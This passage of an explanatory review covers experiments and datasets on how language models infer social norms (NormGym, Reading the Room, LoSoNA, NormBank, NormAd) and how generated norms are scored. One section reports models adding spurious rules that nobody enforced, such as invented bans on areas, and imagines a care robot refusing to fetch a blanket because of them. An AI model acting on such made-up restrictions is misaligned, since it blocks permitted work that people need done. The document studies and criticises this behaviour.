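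Two experiments from late 2026 put language models in her position. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) hid norms in a simulated café, and *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) hid them in a debate between language models. Seokhyun Baek and Gillian Hadfield worked on both.

Behaviour alone is weaker evidence of a norm than behaviour backed by sanctions. In *Behavior is Not Enough*, Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026) had twelve language model agents play a game in groups of four. In each round, every agent received 10 points and chose how many to put into a shared pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally. Steady contributions might come from shared expectations, self-interest or imitation, and an observer can't tell which from the contributions alone. The agents also privately reported what they thought was typical and what they thought was acceptable.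 By the end, they agreed more closely about what was typical. A sanction adds evidence about what is acceptable, since people seldom punish others for departing from a mere habit.

### Why the norms are arbitrary

A model that seems to infer a familiar norm may only be recalling it. If the customers in a simulated café queue in a straight line, a model that joins the back of the line may have learned to do so from its training data rather than from the customers. Both experiments therefore use arbitrary norms, which researchers sometimes call "silly rules," such as queueing in a zigzag or starting every message with the invented word "gramblix." Real groups have such norms too. Li and colleagues mention rules about what to wear on one's head and how far to stand from a stranger, which people enforce as seriously as rules that prevent harm.

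Researchers can also limit recall while keeping the norms plausible. For *LoSoNA*, Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki (2026) wrote 38 group chats whose members follow a hidden norm, such as answering bad news with a practical next step instead of sympathy. The model reads the chat and writes the next message. They discarded a chat if an assistant model followed the norm without seeing anyone else do so. This removes norms that match a chatbot's usual manners, but a model may still recognise a kind of group from its training data.

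Arbitrary norms make the learner's prior almost useless, so the score depends on how well the learner uses the evidence. This makes the test cleaner but less like ordinary norm generation. Inferring Ana's family norm from one refusal, for example, depends mostly on the prior, so a model could do badly in the simulated café and still write a sensible norm for Ana.

An arbitrary norm has no purpose from which a learner could infer its scope. Someone who knows that people take off their shoes to keep dirt out can guess that clean slippers are fine, but nobody can reason this way about a ban on moving on every third turn.

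### A newcomer in a simulated café

NormGym is a small grid laid out as a café, a bank, a library or one of seven other places. Each episode has six to ten agents, whose orange, green or blue shirts show their social group. A language model controls one agent, the newcomer, and scripted planners control the rest. The newcomer has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. On each turn it can move one square or wait. Li and colleagues wrote 50 norms in four families.

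| Family | Number of norms | What the norms restrict | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 12 | Where an agent may go | Nobody may leave through the bottom door. |
| Procedure | 11 | How or when an agent may move | Agents may move only on even-numbered turns. |
| Coordination | 16 | Where agents stand in a queue | The queue runs one step left, then straight back from the counter. |
| Allocation | 11 | Who may use a seat, door or area | At most two agents may be in the marked zone. |

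An agent can always break the norm, but it then loses 20 points and displays a red cross for one turn. Reaching a goal earns 10 points, so one violation cancels the reward for both goals.

Each test has three stages:

1. The newcomer spends 200 steps in the café. On every step, the model sees a picture of the room, chooses an action and writes its current belief about the norm, with a confidence between 0 and 1. At least one other agent ignores the norm, so the newcomer can also see others receive sanctions.
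2. Li and colleagues freeze the last written belief.
3. The model reads that belief in six new episodes of up to 100 steps each. Three take place in the café with new starting positions and goals, and three in a layout that the model has not seen before.

In the new episodes, the shortest route to the goals always breaks the norm, so a model can't succeed by luck. The main score, joint success, counts an episode only if the newcomer reaches both goals without breaking the norm.

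The score needs both conditions because a newcomer can avoid most violations by standing still. Li and colleagues also trained simpler programs by trial and error, for a million steps on each norm. In the café, these programs reached nearly all their goals without penalties, but with penalties they waited on about 55% of steps, and their goal completion fell to 10.7% for one design and 16.0% for the other.

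### What an ordinary exit can show

Nine of the 50 norms are about which door to leave by. Suppose a green agent leaves through the bottom door and is sanctioned with a red cross. Five of the nine norms would explain the sanction. The table shows how the evidence for these five changes when two more agents leave without a sanction.

| Possible norm | A blue agent leaves on the right | An orange agent leaves on the left |
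|---|---|---|
| Nobody may leave through the bottom door. | Fits | Fits |
| Everyone must leave through the right door. | Fits | Ruled out |
| Everyone must leave through the left door. | Ruled out | – |
| Orange agents leave at the bottom, green on the right, blue on the left. | Ruled out | – |
| Orange agents leave on the right, green on the left, blue at the bottom. | Ruled out | – |

The red cross ruled out four norms, and the two ordinary exits ruled out another four. Ordinary behaviour is this informative because every violation in NormGym draws a cross. Any move b without one must therefore satisfy b ∉ S(n), where n is the true norm, just as the permitted action does in a pair of contrasting actions. For Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's Bayesian learner, which received no such markers, each apple left alone was only weak statistical evidence.

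A model in a real newcomer's position has a harder task than the table suggests, because it isn't given a list of candidate norms. It has to think of a norm about shirt colours, for example, before it can rule that norm out.

### How often the models succeeded

The table gives joint success as a percentage. The columns for the four families refer to the café.

| | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation | All norms, café | All norms, new layouts |
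|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human result for each norm | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

Sol's score more than doubled when Li and colleagues told it the norm, so most of its failures came from inferring the norm, not from planning a route. Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals in the café, so it usually failed by breaking the norm on the way. Its score fell by only four points in unfamiliar layouts, so what it had written down was rarely specific to the café. Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3% in the café.

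No model was best at everything. Opus 5 did far better than Sol on queues and worse on sharing seats and space. Each score comes from 33 to 48 episodes, three for each norm, so one or two norms can change it noticeably.

The human figure uses only the best result for each norm, because Li and colleagues wanted to check that people could solve the tasks at all. Fifty people each tried two norms from a random selection of 25, so about four people tried each norm. If each of four people has a 41% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.59⁴, or about 88%. A typical participant could therefore have done worse than Opus 5.

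The comparison between models also becomes outdated quickly. By December 2026, two available models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, were stronger than any model in either experiment.

### Which evidence changed the models' beliefs

To see how the models learned, Li and colleagues had Sol act as a model judge and score every written belief from 1 to 7 against the true norm. For the stronger models, the scores rose quickly over the first 50 steps and then largely levelled off. The newcomers went on breaking norms and receiving sanctions, but their beliefs improved little. (Thirty people reviewed 300 of the judge's scores and agreed with 70% of them, although they saw the judge's reasoning first, which may have swayed them.)

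Beliefs improved most after the newcomer's own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. In one run, Sol wrote that it believed agents must not move within a distance of six from anyone in another social group. Other agents made 173 such moves without a sanction between steps 40 and 96. Any one of these moves refuted the belief, but Sol kept it until its own move received a red cross at step 96.

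Some of the overall pattern would appear even in an ideal learner. A newcomer that acts on its belief gets a red cross only when the belief failed to forbid the move, so nearly every cross shows that the belief was wrong. By contrast, the belief may already have predicted another agent's violation, and no plausible norm would forbid most compliant moves. This doesn't explain the 173 moves that Sol's belief explicitly prohibited.

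The design of the prompt may explain more of the pattern, since the weak response to other agents could come partly from poor image reading or poor records. For each of the last ten steps, the prompt listed every agent's position but described only the newcomer's own sanctions in text, along with up to five older ones. A cross on another agent appeared only as a small red mark in that turn's picture. To use it later, the model had to notice the mark and mention it in its reasoning, which the prompt kept for ten steps. A move without a cross left even less information for the model to use later.

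The human participants, who used the same interface, seem to have done this better. Most reported relying on other agents' behaviour at least as much as on their own violations.

Writing down a belief may also affect learning. Muralidharan and colleagues found that asking agents for their expectations, and showing them their answers in later rounds, raised contributions by 0.58 to 1.39 points out of 10. They tested small, older models, including GPT-4o-mini. The NormGym prompt also repeats the newcomer's latest belief at every step, so an early mistake might last longer because the model keeps reading it.

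### Rules that nobody enforced

A final belief often contained several rules, so Li and colleagues had Sol split each belief into separate rules and classify each rule as correct, partially correct, incorrect, spurious or generic. Spurious rules were additions that the true norm did not support, and generic ones repeated the instructions, for example by saying that agents should avoid collisions.

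Opus 5 often wrote four or more rules. Of all its rules, 43% were spurious, 29% were generic, and only a small fraction were correct or partially correct. Sol wrote fewer rules, and 34% of them were correct or partially correct.

These percentages understate how well Opus 5 did. Each community has only one norm, so a belief that states it perfectly and adds three other rules is 25% correct by this count. One of the hidden norms, for example, was a queue that bends to the left. Opus 5 described the queue correctly but added a route agents should take to the exit and several areas they should avoid.

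That belief as a whole is an overgeneral norm. If q is the norm about the queue and z is the invented ban on certain areas, an agent that follows both treats S(q) ∪ S(z) as forbidden. This set contains everything the community forbids, along with harmless moves.

Joint success barely reflects the difference, because an agent can avoid a few harmless squares and still reach its goals unless an invented ban blocks its way. The extra rules could matter more outside the simulation. Li and colleagues open their paper with a care robot that has to learn the unwritten rules of a care home. Rules about areas made up 41% of Opus 5's spurious rules, and a robot with such rules might refuse to fetch a blanket from a room that everyone uses.

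### Training on other norms

Li and colleagues also tested whether training could improve this kind of learning. They trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. The table shows its accuracy on each training exercise with those 17 norms, and its joint success in the café.

| Training exercise | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
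| No training | – | – | 0.0% |
| Pick the true norm from a list | 16.6% | 47.0% | 3.9% |
| Choose the best permitted action | 26.0% | 55.7% | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 53.4% | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Both choose actions and judge moves | 39.7% | 70.2% | 13.7% |

The model became much better at the exercises, but this hardly helped it in the full task, where even the best result was 13.7% (7 of 51 episodes). After training, the model still revised its beliefs very little in response to other agents.

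One possible reason is that the exercises let a model skip much of the task. It can pick a norm from a list without having to think of one, or study a recorded history without having to decide what to try next. Li and colleagues caution that they trained only a small model, so a larger one might benefit more.

### A debate with a hidden entry rule

In *Reading the Room*, three language models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Two of them follow a hidden norm, and the third is a newcomer. If the newcomer's latest message follows the norm, the others share their answers and reasoning, which improve its accuracy. Otherwise, it receives only the words "No response."

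Wynn and colleagues used 48 norms. They adapted 38 from a test of whether models follow formatting instructions, such as including a smiley or writing exactly three paragraphs. The other ten used invented words, such as "plok" in place of "therefore." Each run had 50 questions with three rounds of discussion. The newcomer mostly watched at first, then took part more and more often.

The newcomer was Gemma-3 4B, a small model, and the other two were copies of GPT-5-nano. In the baseline condition, the newcomer had only a record of its last ten debates to help it. It rarely followed the norm, and its accuracy stayed below 30%. A version that used Claude Sonnet also mostly failed to follow the norms.

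Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", in which another model edits the newcomer's draft before the others see it. They tried four designs.

| Module | How it edits the draft |
|---|---|
| Direct Edit | Makes the draft consistent with transcripts of the other agents, without stating a norm |
| Infer + Edit | Writes a description of the norm from those transcripts, then applies it |
| Contrastive | Compares messages that kept the norm with messages that met a refusal, then writes and applies a norm |
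| Theory of Mind | Estimates what each agent thinks the norm is and how strongly it enforces it, then writes and applies a norm |

How often newcomers kept the norm depended heavily on the model behind the module, averaging 68.5% with Gemma 4 31B, 35.8% with Qwen3 8B and 34.5% with GPT-5 Nano. Direct Edit was the best design overall, at 61.4%, although it never puts the norm into words. Infer + Edit reached 63.3% with Gemma 4 31B but only 5.9% with Qwen3 8B, perhaps because a wrong description leads to a wrong edit. More elaborate reasoning about other agents added little. On six norms, the Theory of Mind module's score rose only from 20.0% to 21.1% when it also estimated how the others saw the newcomer.

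Wynn and colleagues conclude that models need an explicit mechanism for learning norms. But the modules also included hints, since three had instructions to look for a norm and Direct Edit had instructions to match the patterns in the transcripts. The baseline newcomer had instructions to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if others would not engage, with no mention of a norm.

LoSoNA shows that a hint can help some models considerably without any module. When Winiarek and colleagues told models that a local norm might apply, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 36.8% to 84.2% and Claude Fable 5's from 47.4% to 81.6%. GPT-5.5's rate changed little, and Mistral Medium 3.1's fell by 10.5 points. These figures are imprecise because the test used only 38 chats, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judged every answer, including its own. Still, the gains suggest that a strong baseline newcomer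 might have done much better if someone had told it to look for a norm.

The debate scores also depend on both inferring a norm and carrying it out. Newcomers did best with norms that required a small addition, such as a symbol or a fixed phrase, which they followed 60.8% of the time. They followed norms that required a word to appear an exact number of times 17.2% of the time, compared with 41.8% for norms that set only a minimum. A model could infer an exact count correctly and still miscount while writing.

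Arbitrary norms can also differ in difficulty for no obvious reason. Two of the norms differ only in which nonsense word to start with. With Qwen3 8B, Direct Edit kept the "gramblix" norm 62.0% of the time, but the "zorbax" norm only 1.6% of the time.

### Copying habits that no norm requires

A newcomer to a group has to distinguish the behaviour the group enforces from its members' personal habits. Wynn and colleagues gave individual background agents habits such as using a star symbol or the invented word "velmish." The other agents never refused to answer a message for lacking these features. Copying such a habit is over-imitation, since no norm requires it.

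Newcomers that kept the true norm better also copied the habits more. Many newcomers copied habits more often than they kept the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take refusals into account, did so somewhat less.

The written norms contain the same mistake. In one debate, the true norm was to include a lightning bolt, but the Theory of Mind module's written norm required every response to include the lightning bolt, the star, the word "side" and the word "velmish." This norm is overgeneral because it rules out messages that the group would accept. In another debate, the true norm was to include a star, but the Contrastive module's written norm required every response to include "velmish," which is the wrong feature.

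The newcomer should have been able to avoid the overgeneral norm by reading the transcripts. If only one of the two background agents uses the star, the other agent's messages show that the star is optional. A newcomer that includes everything doesn't learn this from its own messages, because the others answer all of them.

Copying a harmless habit can still be sensible. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the norm requires the star. Adding it takes one character, and leaving it out risks losing everything the other agents could contribute, so a cautious newcomer might add it without being convinced that it matters. The written norms are harder to defend because they list the star as a requirement.

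To see whether newcomers would stop copying when it put them at a disadvantage, Wynn and colleagues limited each message to 200 words and introduced habits that used up much of that space. For example, a background agent might open with a fourteen-line sonnet or set out its reasoning in twelve numbered steps. Both the newcomer and the module had the limit in their instructions. In nearly every set-up, the newcomer became much less accurate and kept the true norm less often. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both measures fell by more than half.

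Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence that the models kept copying indiscriminately, and the drop was indeed largest for the set-ups that had copied most in the earlier test. However, a sonnet in a transcript also makes a single lightning bolt harder to spot, so some newcomers may have kept the norm less often because they missed it, not because they had used up their words on poetry.

Children also over-imitate, but they can be more selective. In the usual experiment (described in Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy, 2018), an adult performs one necessary action and one plainly unnecessary one, then gets a reward out of a device. Most children copy both actions. When a puppet then skips the unnecessary one, children often object without prompting, so they seem to think everyone should do it as part of the task. Children in Schmidt and colleagues' study protested in a similar way, enforcing pointless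 actions they had seen only once.

In *Rational over-imitation* (Keupp, Bancken and colleagues, 2016), preschool children copied fewer needless actions when copying meant giving up something material that they wanted. Wynn and colleagues use this study to argue that children weigh a possible norm against what they would lose by following it, and that the models did not. The comparison is suggestive but loose, because the children were doing a simple physical task, while the models had to ration words during a difficult exam question.

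### Why the habits did less harm in NormGym

NormGym includes a similar test with a seemingly different result. Li and colleagues chose eight norms on which Sol had succeeded in every episode, and gave all the other agents a habit that no norm required. For norms about how to move, the other agents all left by the same door. For norms about places and sharing, they moved for one turn and waited for the next. Sol still succeeded in every episode on six of the eight norms, and it never mistook the habit for the community's norm.

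Sol did worse on the two norms that forbade a particular door. When the bottom door was forbidden, Sol interpreted the other agents' pauses as queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

The results of the two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Wynn and colleagues counted every habit the newcomer copied, while Li and colleagues counted episodes in which it reached its goals without a violation. A newcomer that copied the pauses could often still do that within 100 steps. In the movement episodes, the instructions named the door the newcomer had to use, so it could not copy the others' choice of door without failing its task. The six unaffected norms show that a habit did not displace what Sol had learned, but Sol may still have copied the habit.

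On this reading, the extra rules in NormGym and the copied habits in the debate are versions of the same error. Opus 5 described the queue correctly but then invented areas to avoid, much as the module found the lightning bolt but then required a star.

The tests also favored Sol because Li and colleagues used only norms that it had already solved perfectly. A habit might do more harm where Sol is less certain. But selecting perfect scores can exaggerate the damage, since some would probably fall on a second attempt even without a new habit.

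Model strength may explain part of the remaining difference, since Sol is much stronger than the models behind the modules in *Reading the Room*. But among those weaker models, better norm-following came with more copying, so a more capable model isn't necessarily more selective.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's success also depended on the task. When told that a norm might apply, it succeeded in 84.2% of the group chats in LoSoNA but only 24.0% of the café episodes in NormGym. The chats contained no sanctions, but their norms were plausible and the model could read all the evidence as text. In the café, it had to follow several agents through a series of pictures.

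A sanction in NormGym also reveals more about the norm than one in the debate. A red cross marks one agent's move as it happens, and only a few features of the move could be at fault, such as its place, its timing or who was nearby. A refusal in the debate applies to a whole message, in which any word, symbol or paragraph break might be the problem. The background agents always follow the norm, so only the newcomer is refused, and it can't learn from others' mistakes.

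Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should ask whether a message would have been refused without a particular feature. A newcomer could test this by leaving out the star once and seeing whether the others still answer. The modules that write a norm hinder this test because they edit each draft to fit the whole norm. If that norm includes the star, the star stays in, the others answer, and the newcomer gets no sign that it was optional.

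## Writing scope and exceptions into a norm

In the debate experiment, some of the written norms were overgeneral because they included features nobody required. A norm can also be overgeneral because it leaves out exceptions. "It is wrong to lie" has no exception for surprise parties, poker or lies that protect someone from a killer, so a system that applied it to every lie would condemn all three.

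### What a short norm commits a speaker to

"It is wrong to lie" is a generic, a sentence that generalises without a word such as "all," "most" or "some." *Generics, Generalism, and Reflective Equilibrium* (Lerner and Leslie, 2013) contrasts generics with universal principles.

| Principle | Effect of one acceptable lie |
|---|---|
| Lying is always wrong. | The principle is false. |
| Lying is always wrong, except to save an innocent person's life. | The principle is false, unless the lie saved a life. |
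| Lying is wrong. | The principle can still be true. |

Someone who says "Lying is wrong" claims that lying and wrongness are connected, but not that any particular share of lies is wrong. In other generics, the connection can be quite loose. As Lerner and Leslie point out, "Snakes are venomous" is true although only 15% of snake species are venomous. "Ducks lay eggs" sounds right but "Ducks are female" does not, even though only female ducks lay eggs.

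Listing an exception can therefore make a norm easier to refute. A surprise party is a counterexample to the principle about saving lives, but not to the plain generic. A list of exceptions seems complete, and particularists doubt that it ever is. A writer can add "usually," as in the approved Social Chemistry rule about tipping cashiers, to signal that there are exceptions without naming them.

Suppose a group condemns every lie except those it excuses. The sentence "Lying is wrong" leaves out the exceptions. It can still be true as a generic, a kind of generalization that allows exceptions, but a reader who takes it to mean "All lies are wrong" will infer a norm that is too broad.

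People often read generics this way. *Exceptions, Instantiations, and Overgeneralization* (Allaway, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which people accepted "All ducks lay eggs" about half the time, and almost 20% of the time even when they had just judged that male ducks don't. Lerner and Leslie argue that the same mistake leads people to endorse universal moral principles. If they are right, asking people whether lying is always wrong is a poor way to find the scope of their norm, and asking about particular lies would work better.

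### How models read generic sentences

Language models seem to make a similar mistake. Kirkpatrick and Sterken (2025), in *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 28 models questions such as whether "Chuck is cute" follows deductively from "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat." It doesn't, because Chuck might be an exception. On average, the models accepted this kind of inference about 75% of the time, as often as when the first sentence began with "All cats." Some models may simply have tended to answer yes.

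The best models did much better when asked whether a conclusion was reasonable. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered about 96% of the core questions correctly, including some in which a narrow generic overrides a broad one, as "Penguins don't fly" overrides "Birds fly." This suggests that a model may apply a written exception but fail to allow for one that nobody has mentioned.

Those models date from 2024 or earlier. Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, studied twelve models, including the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash. They compared the models' ratings of generics with an equation that earlier researchers had fitted to people's ratings:

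A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01(P × C)

Here A is how acceptable the sentence is, from −3 to 3. P is how likely a member of the kind is to have the property, from 0 to 100, and C is how strongly the property points to that kind over similar ones, from −3 to 3. If someone rates "Mosquitoes carry malaria" at 10 for P and 2.5 for C, A is about 1.2, so the sentence is acceptable even though that person thinks most mosquitoes don't carry malaria.

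The models combined the two factors in much the same way, though less clearly, and gave most weight to whether the sentence was factually true. Abassy and colleagues used sentences about kinds of things, such as ducks and cars, so the results may not apply to norms. If they do, a model's agreement that lying is wrong reveals little about how many lies it would condemn.

### What counts as an exception

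*Penguins Don't Fly* (Allaway, Hwang and colleagues, 2022) defines an exception to a generic such as "Birds can fly" as a member of the kind that lacks the property. Its system generated about 12,600 cases where a generic holds and 6,300 exceptions, for some 650 generics. By the same definition, an exception to "It is wrong to lie" is a lie that is not wrong.

The 2024 paper adds that emphasis can change which cases are exceptions. Someone who says "BIRDS can fly" to correct a child who thinks squirrels can is making a claim about which animals fly, so the exceptions are other flying animals, such as bats. Norms can be ambiguous in the same way. "You should not eat on the bus" may be a rule about buses in particular, or a rule about crowded shared spaces that was stated on a bus. A speaker can stress a word to show which is meant, but a written norm usually doesn't mark the stress.

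### Giving each condition a slot

One way to make the scope explicit is to replace the sentence with a form. Olson and Forbus (2022), in *Learning Norms via Natural Language Teachings*, built a program that converts sentences into norm frames with four slots. This is their frame for eating on a bus:

| Slot | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context | On a bus |
| Behaviour | Eating |
| Evaluation | Not required (either optional or impermissible) |
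| Prevalence | Rare |

The program has separate slots for evaluation and prevalence, so it can distinguish injunctive norms from descriptive ones. For example, it can record both that cheating is wrong and that people often cheat.

The program also combines evidence from different speakers. It assigns a weight of 0.9 to each sentence's claim and leaves 0.1 uncommitted. In one example, a bus driver and a sign both permit eating on the bus, two friends forbid it, and a stranger says you should do it. The program multiplies the weights and rescales them, giving beliefs of about 0.47 each for "optional" and "impermissible," and 0.04 for "obligatory."

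The apparent even split over a single norm could come from a condition missing from the frame. The driver may have been thinking of a sandwich and the friends of a hot curry, in which case they don't disagree. The program can't detect the missing condition, because it merges all sentences with the same behaviour and context, and its context slot holds only a location.

In tests, the program recognised all 100 sentences that stated a norm and wrongly found a norm in 4 of 135 others. It then answered all 94 questions about what it had learned from those same sentences. The questions tested whether it had stored the norms accurately, but not whether the norms had the right scope.

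*NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) allowed many more conditions. Crowd workers were given a setting and a behaviour, and asked when the behaviour would be expected, okay or unexpected. They could specify people's roles, attributes such as age, other behaviour and features of the environment, and join these conditions with "and" or "or." For example, spitting at a dentist's office is unexpected from the dentist, and also from a patient who is checking in. Unlike the general norm "It is rude to spit," these conditions don't apply to a patient in the chair.

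NormBank contains 155,000 norms, with an average of 2.63 conditions each. The conditions can interact. It is typically okay for a waiter to drink soda, and okay to drink soda while working, but not okay for a waiter to drink soda while working. A learner that considered each condition separately would get this case wrong.

A small model, RoBERTa, classified 75.4% of the test norms correctly. When models wrote the conditions themselves, raters judged 61% of GPT-3's situations correct, compared with 55% of those written by the crowd workers. These models are now several generations old, but the low human score still shows how hard it is to state conditions that other people will accept. Some disagreements came from differences in knowledge. One worker marked honouring your ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, while another, who didn't know the custom, marked it as unexpected.

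NormBank's labels also fit injunctive norms poorly. The label "expected" covers both what duty requires and what is very likely to happen, while Olson and Forbus's frames represent the two separately.

### Conditions that never reach the norm

A model given a detailed description of a situation can still write a norm that leaves out most of it. *Multi-Cultural Norm Base* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2024) described conversations using ten factors, including culture, place, topic, formality, and the two speakers' ages and relative power. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote norms from each description that named a culture, an action and a situation. After filtering, about 156,000 norms for six cultures remained, based on 29,000 descriptions.

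Native raters scored 200 norms from each culture. The norms averaged 3.83 out of 5 for correctness, and British norms scored lowest, at 3.16. Pham and colleagues found that the model did not use all the factors, which in many cases left the norms too general.

Leaving out a factor is sometimes correct. If a greeting is polite between colleagues of any age, the norm should not mention age. The ratings can't show which omissions were harmful, and the "relatableness" rating may even have rewarded norms that were too broad, because a norm scored high if it applied in many situations.

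### Collecting exceptions with their reasons

In *What Makes it Ok to Set a Fire?*, Rao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) began with short norms from Social Chemistry 101 and looked for circumstances that would change the judgement. For example, setting a fire is more acceptable at a barbecue and less acceptable as revenge. It is also less acceptable in a field of dry grass, because the fire is likely to burn out of control.

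They produced these circumstances in stages:

1. GPT-3 wrote circumstances and reasons for 60,000 actions.
2. A second model, trained on human ratings, removed the poor ones.
3. A smaller model, Flan-T5, learned from the rest and wrote new ones.
4. The researchers filtered this output for quality and repetition, trained the smaller model on what remained, and then repeated the process.

The resulting dataset has 578,000 circumstances, each with a reason, for 115,000 actions. In a sample of 1,000, human raters judged 85.9% of the circumstances and 98.5% of the reasons valid. Raters accepted 71% of the first-ranked circumstances from a final model trained on the dataset, compared with 56% for GPT-3, its original teacher.

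A circumstance is valid if it makes the action more or less acceptable, even if the verdict stays the same, so not every valid circumstance is an exception. For example, lying to avoid an awkward conversation may be less bad than lying for money but still wrong.

Reasons can help turn a list of circumstances into a norm. If dry grass matters because a fire there could burn out of control, then a high wind matters too, and a barbecue is acceptable because its fire stays in a metal box. A single condition, "where it could get out of control," can replace a long list of places. Allaway and colleagues describe a similar theory of generics, in which "Birds fly" implies that something about birds, such as working wings, makes them able to fly. The exceptions are birds in which this cause is blocked. By analogy, a norm's exceptions would be the cases where its reason does not apply, and a learner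 who has heard the reason could work out many of them without a list.

### Applying a country, a value or a rule

*NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) tests how much detail a model needs, using 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. The stories don't name the country. Models received one of three kinds of help and judged whether a character's conduct was acceptable, unacceptable or neither.

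In one story, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The table shows the help for this story and the accuracy across all the stories tested, with a range for the three best models at each level.

| Help | In Michael's story | Best models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Egypt | 51–56% | – |
| Country and abstract value | Egypt, and appreciation for the host's effort | 59–63% | 91.6% |
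| Specific rule of thumb | Leave a little food on your plate to show appreciation | 71–88% | 95.6% |

Adding an abstract value helped a little, and replacing it with a specific rule helped much more. For example, the value alone does not reveal Michael's violation, because he clears his plate out of appreciation for the meal. A reader also has to know how guests in Egypt show appreciation. The people who received only the country and value had this kind of knowledge, because they were students from the three countries in their test of just 36 stories. The gap therefore reflects both what the models knew about each country and how well they applied abstract norms. Rao and colleagues did not test the value without the country, which might have separated the two.

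Models also sometimes misjudged stories that the specific rule did not cover. When the correct answer was "neither," five leading models averaged 42% even when given the rule, while people scored 98%. In one such story, Alex shares his lunch with an unexpected guest, and the rule is that you may compliment food whether or not you like it. A model that judges Alex by this rule applies it beyond its scope. However, the errors may be partly due to the question's wording, which asks whether Alex's conduct was acceptable. Most people would say that sharing lunch is acceptable.

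These scores are from 2024. GPT-4 scored highest when given a specific rule, at 87.6%, but it had also written the stories. The next best model scored 81.8%. More recently, GPT-5.6 Sol usually succeeded in the simulated café once the researchers had told it the norm. Those norms were about doors, queues and seats, so the result is little evidence of how newer models would apply "appreciate your host's effort."

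### What each added condition costs

A specific norm is easier to apply but covers fewer cases. If a norm condemns the set S, and C is the set of cases that meet a new condition, adding that condition narrows the condemned set to S ∩ C. An exception E also narrows it, to S \ E. Adding a condition to the exception can widen the condemned set again, but makes the norm's wording even longer.

The number of possible situations also grows quickly. The ten factors in the Multi-Cultural Norm Base allow about 64 million combinations, if age and gender can differ between the two speakers. Many of these are implausible, but the 29,000 descriptions cover less than 0.05% of the total. A norm that specified every factor would apply to only one combination. Ziems and colleagues warn that some situations need too many conditions to be practical, or can't reasonably be expressed as a set of conditions at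 all.

Suppose Omar tells a buyer that his car has never been in a crash, although it hit a gatepost last winter. A model could infer any of these norms:

- **Any lie:** It is wrong to lie.
- **Gain:** It is wrong to lie for your own gain at someone else's expense.
- **Gain, except games:** It is wrong to lie for your own gain at someone else's expense, except in games where players expect it.
- **This car:** It is wrong to tell a buyer that a blue 2015 hatchback has never been in a crash when it hit a gatepost last winter.

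The table compares them with the verdicts that most people would probably give. A dash means that the norm does not condemn the lie.

| Lie | Likely verdict | Any lie | Gain | Gain, except games | This car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar lies about his car. | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| A seller claims that a damp flat is dry. | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | – |
| A poker player says she has bad cards. | Fine | Wrong | Wrong | – | – |
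| A woman denies planning her friend's surprise party. | Fine | Wrong | – | – | – |
| A man invents a rumour about his neighbour out of spite. | Wrong | Wrong | – | – | – |

The first norm is too general because it forbids what the poker player and the woman planning the party do. Adding the condition about gain fixes the party case, and the exception for games fixes the poker case. The resulting norm is usable because it still forbids the lie about the flat, but at 20 words it is twice as long as the average rule in Social Chemistry 101. The norm about the hatchback allows every harmless lie in the table only because it covers nothing except Omar's lie, so it would not help a model judge the seller of the damp flat.

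The usable norm no longer distinguishes a lie told to arrange a surprise party from a false rumour spread out of spite, because the same condition excuses both. This does no harm if the system has another norm against malicious rumours, but otherwise the system will let the rumour pass.

One way to decide whether to keep a condition is to ask if removing it would change the verdict on a case the system is likely to handle. By this test, the colour of Omar's car can be left out. A chatbot that gives advice about poker should keep the exception for games, but a system that only checks car advertisements doesn't need it.

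## Scoring generated norms against references

The norms about Omar's lie could be compared by the verdicts they imply on other lies, but most benchmarks use a method that takes less work. They have one reference norm for each action, usually written by a person, and score a generated norm by how closely it resembles the reference. Some scores compare the wording and others the meaning, and the grader may be a formula, a person or another language model.

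### Counting shared words

ROUGE-L comes from research on automatic summaries. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, based it on the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of words that two sentences share in the same order, even with other words in between. If the reference X has m words and the generated norm Y has n words,

R = LCS(X, Y) / m

P = LCS(X, Y) / n

ROUGE-L = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

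R (recall) is the share of the reference that the generated norm reproduces, and P (precision) is the share of the generated norm that comes from the reference. The number β sets how much recall counts. With β = 1, the formula simplifies to 2 × LCS / (m + n).

Suppose the reference is "It is wrong to cheat on an exam," which has eight words. The opposite norm, "It is not wrong to cheat on an exam," has nine words and contains all eight in order, so it scores 16/17, or about 0.94. "Students should do their own work in tests" shares no words with the reference and scores 0.

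| Generated norm | Compared with the reference | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| It is not wrong to cheat on an exam. | Opposite | 0.94 |
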